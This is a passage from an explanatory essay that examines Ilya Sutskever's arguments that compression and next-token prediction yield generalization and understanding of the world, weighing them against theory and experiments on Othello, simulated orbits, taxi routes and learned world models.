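The forum post *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?* asks whether ordinary compressors also depend on the order of their data. Many do, including the common program gzip, which looks for repetitions only within the last 32 kilobytes and so saves more space when similar files are next to each other. A network that depends on order can therefore still be a compressor, though not an ideal one. As Kim notes in *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, the theory applies only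 to the program that a search finds, not to how the search works. It therefore can't be used to decide in what order to train a network, or whether to mix X and Y.

### Time limits

Sutskever's case for joint compression relied on the symmetry of information, which assumes programs with unlimited time. Goldberg and colleagues point out that the symmetry fails in general for programs with a time limit, and that whether particular versions hold is connected to open questions such as P versus NP.

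Even the shortest possible joint code for X and Y can give a false idea of how well anyone can predict Y from X. For example, let Y be two random 1,000-bit primes and let X be their product. A fast program can output both X and Y from about 2,000 bits by storing the primes and multiplying them. Outputting X alone also takes about 2,000 bits, so the difference suggests that Y needs almost no extra bits once X is known. This is true with unlimited time, because a program can try every possible divisor. But if no fast program can factor such numbers, a fast program that reads X still needs hundreds of bits to output Y.

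Photographs and their labels are presumably easier to handle than products of primes, but a general argument can't rest on that assumption. Goldberg and colleagues warn that a good overall compression rate doesn't guarantee accurate conditional predictions. They also describe a more encouraging result by Hirahara and Nanashima. For a fixed level of accuracy, a fast program can learn to predict data from a source symbol by symbol if and only if time-limited block-by-block codes come close to the shortest possible average length. Training a language model shortens a code of this kind, but Goldberg and colleagues say these results don't yet give guarantees for actual language models.

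*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that predicts labels for a stream of data from any unknown process that a program can simulate in polynomial time. It proves that the algorithm's regret per prediction shrinks towards zero, at a rate that depends on the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of the process. However, the labels must come from a fixed function in a class of VC dimension d, and the running time for T predictions grows roughly as T^d, which is far too slow for a class as rich as a large network's. The algorithm also relies on a universal simulator that can generate whole sequences quickly. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as multiplying primes appears to be), no fast program can make this simulator continue a given sequence, which is the task a language model performs.

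### Near-optimal compression

Even without a time limit, the symmetry theorem helps only a compressor that is extremely close to the optimum. Suppose the shortest joint code for X and Y is 10^13 bits long, and a network's code is within 0.1% of that, so it can be up to 10^10 bits longer than necessary. A plain list of ImageNet's 1.28 million training labels takes about 12.8 million bits. The network could store them all without learning anything from X and still be within 0.1% of the optimum. For the 10,000 labels in the earlier example, ruling this out would require a joint code within one part in 300 million of the shortest.

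One answer is that the waste is unlikely to fall entirely on Y. The patterns that help with Y, such as the shapes of animals, also occur throughout X, so a compressor that missed them would lose bits there too. This is less convincing for rare patterns than for common ones. A skill that saves 100 million bits across X accounts for only 0.001% of the total, so a network could lack it and still have an excellent loss. In practice, people avoid the problem by fine-tuning the network or fitting a probe and measuring the loss on Y by itself. But then their confidence comes from that measurement, and the theorem about joint compression adds little.

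### Measurements on trained networks

Whether better compression improves performance on tasks must then be tested by experiment. Yan and colleagues did this with models that predict the next pixel in 32 × 32 images. For each of several computing budgets, they trained networks of seven shapes, with more data for the smaller ones. They then looked for the best balance between network size and data on three measures: next-pixel loss, linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet, and the quality of the lower half of an image when the network generated it from the upper half.

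All three improved predictably with more computing power. The team used the smaller runs to predict that a network with five times the largest budget would reach 46.39% accuracy, and it reached 46.41%. But for a given budget, good completions required more data per weight than either the lowest loss or the best classification did, so the best compressor of pixels wasn't the best at completing pictures. The broad trend supports Sutskever, but a small improvement in code length won't necessarily improve every task.

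Evidence also suggests that networks are biased toward functions with short descriptions. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that large networks can fit pure noise but tend to learn simple functions when the data has structure. Wilson cites Goldblum and colleagues (2024), who found that larger language models generate sequences of lower Kolmogorov complexity than smaller ones. Once their trained weights are compressed, larger networks can even take less storage than smaller ones.

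This preference repairs the supervised guarantee with which Sutskever began his talk. Instead of the number of functions a network could represent, Wilson's version uses the complexity of the one function h that training found:

Test(h) ≤ Train(h) + √( (K(h) ln 2 + ln 1/δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of training examples, and K(h) is the length of the shortest program for h, given the architecture. The size of the compressed network gives an upper bound on K(h). Lotfi and colleagues used a related method to show, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights misclassifies at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10 images.

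Wilson gives SGD less credit than Sutskever does. Training on the whole dataset at every step, instead of small batches, works nearly as well. One group got competitive results by drawing weights at random until the loss was low. Wilson's explanation is that simple functions which generalize well take up far more of the space of possible weights than functions which overfit. On this view, SGD mainly helps reach a low loss in a reasonable time, and the simplicity comes from the network. This supports the claim that networks resemble short programs, but preferring simple functions is much weaker than coming within one part in 300 million of the shortest code.

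In *The Kolmogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) asked language models to do what an ideal compressor would do and write the shortest program that outputs a given sequence. Llama-3.1-405B's programs failed to reproduce sequences of text, audio and DNA 78% of the time, and GPT-4o's failed 40% of the time. Both models date from 2024, and coding models have since improved so much that these rates are out of date. The test also bears only indirectly on Sutskever's claim, because he regarded the trained network itself as the program.

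One of their illustrations, a sequence of 74 bytes (592 bits), is more relevant. It consists mostly of runs of numbers that go up in equal steps, yet gzip couldn't shorten it at all. A language model's predictions encoded it in 416 bits, not counting the model's weights, which is 30% more than the 320 bits taken by a short program that a person could write by hand. The team chose an unusually regular sequence to make the point. Nobody knows how large the gap is for ordinary text, because nobody can compute the shortest program for it.

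## Whether predicting the next token requires understanding the world

In interviews in the spring of 2023, Sutskever made the stronger claim that a model that predicts text well enough must understand the world behind the text. In March, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to him that next-token prediction might let a model match people but never surpass them. Sutskever replied that good prediction requires understanding the "underlying reality" from which each token came. He argued that the statistics of text come from people, who have thoughts and feelings and act on them. To compress those statistics, he reasoned, a model has to work out what about people produces them.

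He inferred that such a model could predict what someone wiser than anyone in its data would do. It would have learned from ordinary people how particular traits affect behaviour, so one could ask it about a person with far greater insight. He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

The day after OpenAI released GPT-4 that same month, he spoke with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. In the transcript, *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI) and Jensen Huang (NVIDIA CEO)* (2023), he calls text a "projection of the world" and says that a network captures the world at higher resolution as its predictions improve. His example is a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page. To predict that name, a reader has to have followed the plot and the clues.

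He also pointed out that networks trained only on text still learn that red is closer to orange than to blue. A person hears only about a billion words in a lifetime and so needs sight to learn such facts, but a network is trained on trillions of words and gradually picks up visual facts from them. Sutskever therefore thought of text and images as having an exchange rate, and doubted that any fact was impossible to learn from text.

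In April he put the claim more cautiously in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023). He told the audience that it's hard to say what understanding means for a neural network, but easy to measure and reduce its prediction error. Prediction, he said, is how you "operationalize understanding". This makes prediction a measurable substitute for understanding, but prediction can improve without understanding improving as much.

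### The detective novel in bits

The argument is that the next word often depends on facts about the world, so a model that ignores those facts gives worse predictions. Under this argument, trained networks predict too well to be ignoring the facts, and a network that uses them to predict has understood them.

The weak claim is that training makes the predictions good enough, because "well enough" describes a limit that real training doesn't reach. A perfect predictor would name the murderer whenever the clues identify them, but a real model is imperfect, and the loss that training reduces is an average over all tokens. Defenders of the claim sometimes challenge sceptics to write down something about the world that a language model can't grasp. They then point out that a perfect predictor of text would have written the same answer, which is true but doesn't show that a real model would.

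Suppose the novel has ten suspects and 150,000 tokens. A model that gives each suspect equal probability needs log2(10), or 3.32 bits, to encode the culprit's name. A model can use fewer bits without using the evidence, for example by learning that the first person arrested in such books is usually innocent.

| What the model has worked out | Probability of the right name | Bits for the name | Bits saved per token of the book |
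|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 3.32 | 0 |
| Habits of the genre rule out seven suspects | 33% | 1.58 | 0.000012 |
| The clues point strongly to the culprit | 90% | 0.15 | 0.000021 |
| The clues prove who did it | 100% | 0 | 0.000022 |

At 2.5 bits per token, the whole book takes 375,000 bits. Solving the crime lowers the average from 2.5 to about 2.49998, and knowing the genre is enough to get half of that reduction. A model that suspects the culprit early will also predict that character's lies and evasions better, but even a saving a hundred times larger would be less than 0.1% of the total. So a model can score almost as well without solving the crime.

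One reply is that such savings recur across a huge corpus. Detective novels alone don't save enough. If the corpus contains 100,000 of them, naming every culprit saves about 332,000 bits. In a code that includes the model's description, that would offset about 21,000 weights of 16 bits each, which is very few for a model that can identify culprits. But keeping track of who knows what and noticing contradictions also help predict court reports, histories and ordinary conversations. If these skills save 3 bits once every 10,000 tokens, they save 300 million bits over a trillion tokens, enough to offset nearly 19 million weights. As with compression in general, the reply works better for common patterns than for rare ones.

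Hard inferences also matter more as training goes on. A network first learns spelling, grammar and common phrases, and after that it can only improve by learning something harder. Suppose 2.3 of the 2.5 bits per token come from choices that no reader could predict. The skills in the example save 0.0003 bits per token, which is 0.15% of the 0.2 bits the network can still save. Once only 0.01 bits remain, the same saving is 3% of what's left. However, nobody knows how much of the loss on real text is unpredictable, so a model's loss doesn't show how close it is to this stage.

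The novel also requires the model to give its probabilities for the name without writing out its reasoning. Sutskever told Patel that the models of the time were bad at multistep reasoning in their heads, but quite good when allowed to think out loud. At the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, he argued that a ten-layer network can do whatever a person can do in a tenth of a second. Solving a murder takes a person longer than that, so a model might fail to predict the name and still find the culprit if asked to go through the evidence.

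### Early evidence from reviews and board games

Sutskever's own evidence came from a 2017 experiment with Alec Radford and Rafal Jozefowicz. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews (82 million of them, according to The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*). One unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative, though they had given the network no such labels. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), an edited transcript of the conversation with Huang, he gives Radford much of the credit and calls the work a precursor to the first GPT model.

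Sentiment is a favourable case for the theory. An angry reviewer chooses different words throughout the review, so tracking the anger saves bits all the way through, whereas knowing the culprit's name saves them mostly in one place. The discovery shows that prediction can produce a useful feature that the network was not explicitly trained to learn. It is weaker evidence on whether a network learns anything about the products.

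Researchers have used the board game Othello to look for a representation of a world outside the text. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves and found that probes could read the state of the board from its activations. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the result depends on whether the pieces are described as black and white or as the current player's and the opponent's. But a successful probe doesn't by itself show that the network uses the information.

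In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether networks use the board when they learn a new task. They assigned random labels to Othello positions, fine-tuned each network on a small sample, and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer pre-trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703 and one that started from random weights scored 0.708, so pre-training had not taught the network to rely on the board.

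When the team fine-tuned networks to output the board itself, the boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The networks had recovered enough of the board to predict legal moves. We would expect this from training on next moves alone, since a model can avoid illegal moves without distinguishing between boards that have the same legal ones.

### Orbits without Newton's law

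Vafa and colleagues also tested a case where prediction was almost perfect. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on planets' positions, recorded at regular intervals, in 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation. The team then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that described its force predictions.

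Under Newton's law, the gravitational force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The resulting formulas looked nothing like this, and each of five samples of solar systems gave a different one. For one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, and distance didn't appear at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

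This is a problem for Sutskever even if training reaches the limit, because a model can predict positions extremely well without representing forces. *From Kepler to Newton*, a 2026 reply by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, helps to explain how. They found that the original model had only a crude map of space. It cut each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens and had no built-in information that neighbouring tokens meant neighbouring places. They switched to continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors wouldn't accumulate.

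Their own transformer then learned different things depending on how many past positions it was given. With only the last two, its activations encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). With the last hundred, they encoded the shape of the ellipse instead (R² of about 0.998), and the force less accurately (about 0.9). Like Johannes Kepler before Newton, the second model in effect fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit and continued the curve. It also predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

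So the better predictor had the less Newtonian representation. One can defend Sutskever, because he claimed that a network learns the process that produced its data. Vafa's team left out the planets' pull on one another and computed each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, so an ellipse describes that process exactly. The positions give no evidence for forces over ellipses. But this defence narrows the claim, since people who say a model understands planetary motion usually expect it to handle questions about forces. Liu and colleagues suspect that a model that learned only ellipses would fail on motions unlike those in its training data.

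### Maps, rules and hidden steps

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. The most accurate one chose legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its routes was full of impossible roads. They concluded that it was very far from having learned the real map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found the map inside the same network. At one layer, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they activated the representation of an intersection and gave the network a move, the representation of the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets. Another part of the network encoded the direction of the destination. When they disabled it, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

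The impossible roads came from errors in how the network tracked its current position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so their representations overlap. When the signal for the current position weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the network can then output a turn that doesn't exist. This happens mainly at positions on long rides that are still far from the destination. Such positions make up 0.1% of all positions in ordinary rides but 5.4% in the test. Strengthening the correct signal removed much of the error.

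Prediction produced a map of the city here, which supports Sutskever. But errors in situations that make up a thousandth of the data hardly affect the loss, so training did little to correct them, just as it does little to teach a model to solve murders. The result also shows that bad behaviour is weak evidence that a network has no world model. For the orbit model, the internal evidence of a world model was poor as well, because its map of space was crude.

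Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, asked whether networks learn the rules of a world or only individual facts about it. One of their worlds had 1,024 places and two moves, left and right, that undid each other. The networks trained on 95% of the moves, and the rule was enough to work out the other 5%. For example, if left leads from place 2 to place 1, right must lead from 1 back to 2.

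Networks that saw every place along a path learned the training moves but did no better than chance on the other moves. The shortest program for this world would store only the left moves, in about 8,800 bits, and derive the right moves from the rule. These networks behaved as if they had stored the left and right moves separately, so they missed the one regularity a good compressor would use.

Hiding the intermediate places changed this. A network that had to predict where two moves lead, without seeing where the first one ended, got at least 93% of the held-out moves right. Across several kinds of rules and network designs, the average was 96%, though no network learned rules such as "three steps bring you back to the start". Inferences that depended on other inferences were harder. In one world, accuracy was 95% on moves that followed directly from the training data and 49% on moves that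 required one more inference. Training on longer paths raised the 49% to 95%.

In one experiment, language models were fine-tuned on sentences about family trees. When the sentences named everyone in the chain, such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", the models answered about 1% of new questions about grandparents correctly. When the sentences left out the middle person (here, Ines), they answered 73% correctly. Both groups trained on next-token prediction, so the difference came from what the text left for the model to work out. A detective novel resembles the second kind of sentence because its author leaves out the steps between the clues and the culprit's name. This suggests that models learn more from text that leaves out steps than from text that spells everything out.

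The design of a network also affects how it organizes what it learns, even when different designs predict equally well. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares transformers and recurrent networks trained on random walks over a grid. Both reached the lowest possible loss, but only the transformers formed a separate, readable representation of the walker's situation.

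### Responses to the claim

Some readers found Sutskever's answer to Patel convincing. Others objected that if predicting any data from the world were enough, OpenAI could have trained on random video and radio signals instead of working so hard to collect human writing. On this view, text works so well because people have already observed the world and condensed what they found. A model can learn from this work easily, but to go further it has to observe reality itself, which is much slower. Progress would then slow around the human level but not stop.

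This objection is compatible with the claim that text teaches a model about the world, and mainly weakens the inference about a wiser person. Such a person's behaviour might follow from combinations of traits already in the data, but a new fact about the world might not. Recombination can still achieve a lot, since many discoveries come from combining what different people already knew.

The New Atlantis quoted Sutskever's claim in the summer of 2024 and contrasted it with the view of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that language models can't understand because they lack models of the world. The magazine mostly agreed with Sutskever about what scale could achieve, but took the models' frequent false statements as a sign that their picture of the world was flawed or poorly grounded. It also argued that the dispute was becoming outdated because developers increasingly used reinforcement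 learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores for its outputs. Models trained this way no longer simply predicted internet text.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an Astral Codex Ten post that doesn't discuss Sutskever, Scott Alexander argues that prediction describes how training shaped a network, not what goes on inside it. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. Many neuroscientists also believe that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. To show what goes on inside a network, Alexander cites a study of how Anthropic's model Claude predicts line breaks. Claude tracks its position in the line with curves in a six-dimensional space and rotates them to compare lengths, which is very different from looking up likely words in a table.

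This is a good answer to the objection that a next-token predictor can't understand because it only predicts, but it doesn't establish Sutskever's claim that good prediction requires understanding. The orbit model also had complex internal mechanisms, and they didn't include Newton's law.

### Sutskever's later view

In November 2025, after leaving OpenAI and founding Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever gave Patel a second interview. He now said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem. A model could do very well on hard tests, yet introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He expected a hundred times more scale to make a difference but not to transform everything.

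Sutskever had said part of this at Stanford in 2023: people learn more from far less data, and a student can learn calculus from two textbooks and perhaps 200 exercises. He still described the data for pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text) as the world projected onto text, though he now added that people do the projecting. But he had become less optimistic. In 2023 he had told Huang that reliability was the biggest obstacle to making the models useful, and that a little more research along existing lines would perhaps overcome it.

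The two views are compatible if the 2023 claim is only about what very good prediction would require. A model can predict ordinary text well and still fail in situations that ordinary text rarely covers, as the taxi network did. But the later view conflicts with the inference about a wiser person, because predicting someone unlike anyone in the data requires generalizing beyond the data, which Sutskever later said models do badly.

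He put part of the blame on reinforcement learning. Companies choose the tasks for it themselves, and he suspected that they often take inspiration from the tests on which they want to look good. He compared the result to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a gifted classmate who practised for 100 hours. Citing posts on Twitter, he said that companies now appeared to spend more computing power on reinforcement learning than on pre-training. The failures he described therefore occur in models trained with both methods.

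The same is true of their successes. In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that had been open for decades, so models can now do things that nobody in their training data had done. But developers also train these systems by reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct proof even if no person would have written it. Measuring how much prediction contributes would require testing the models on the same problems as they were before reinforcement learning.
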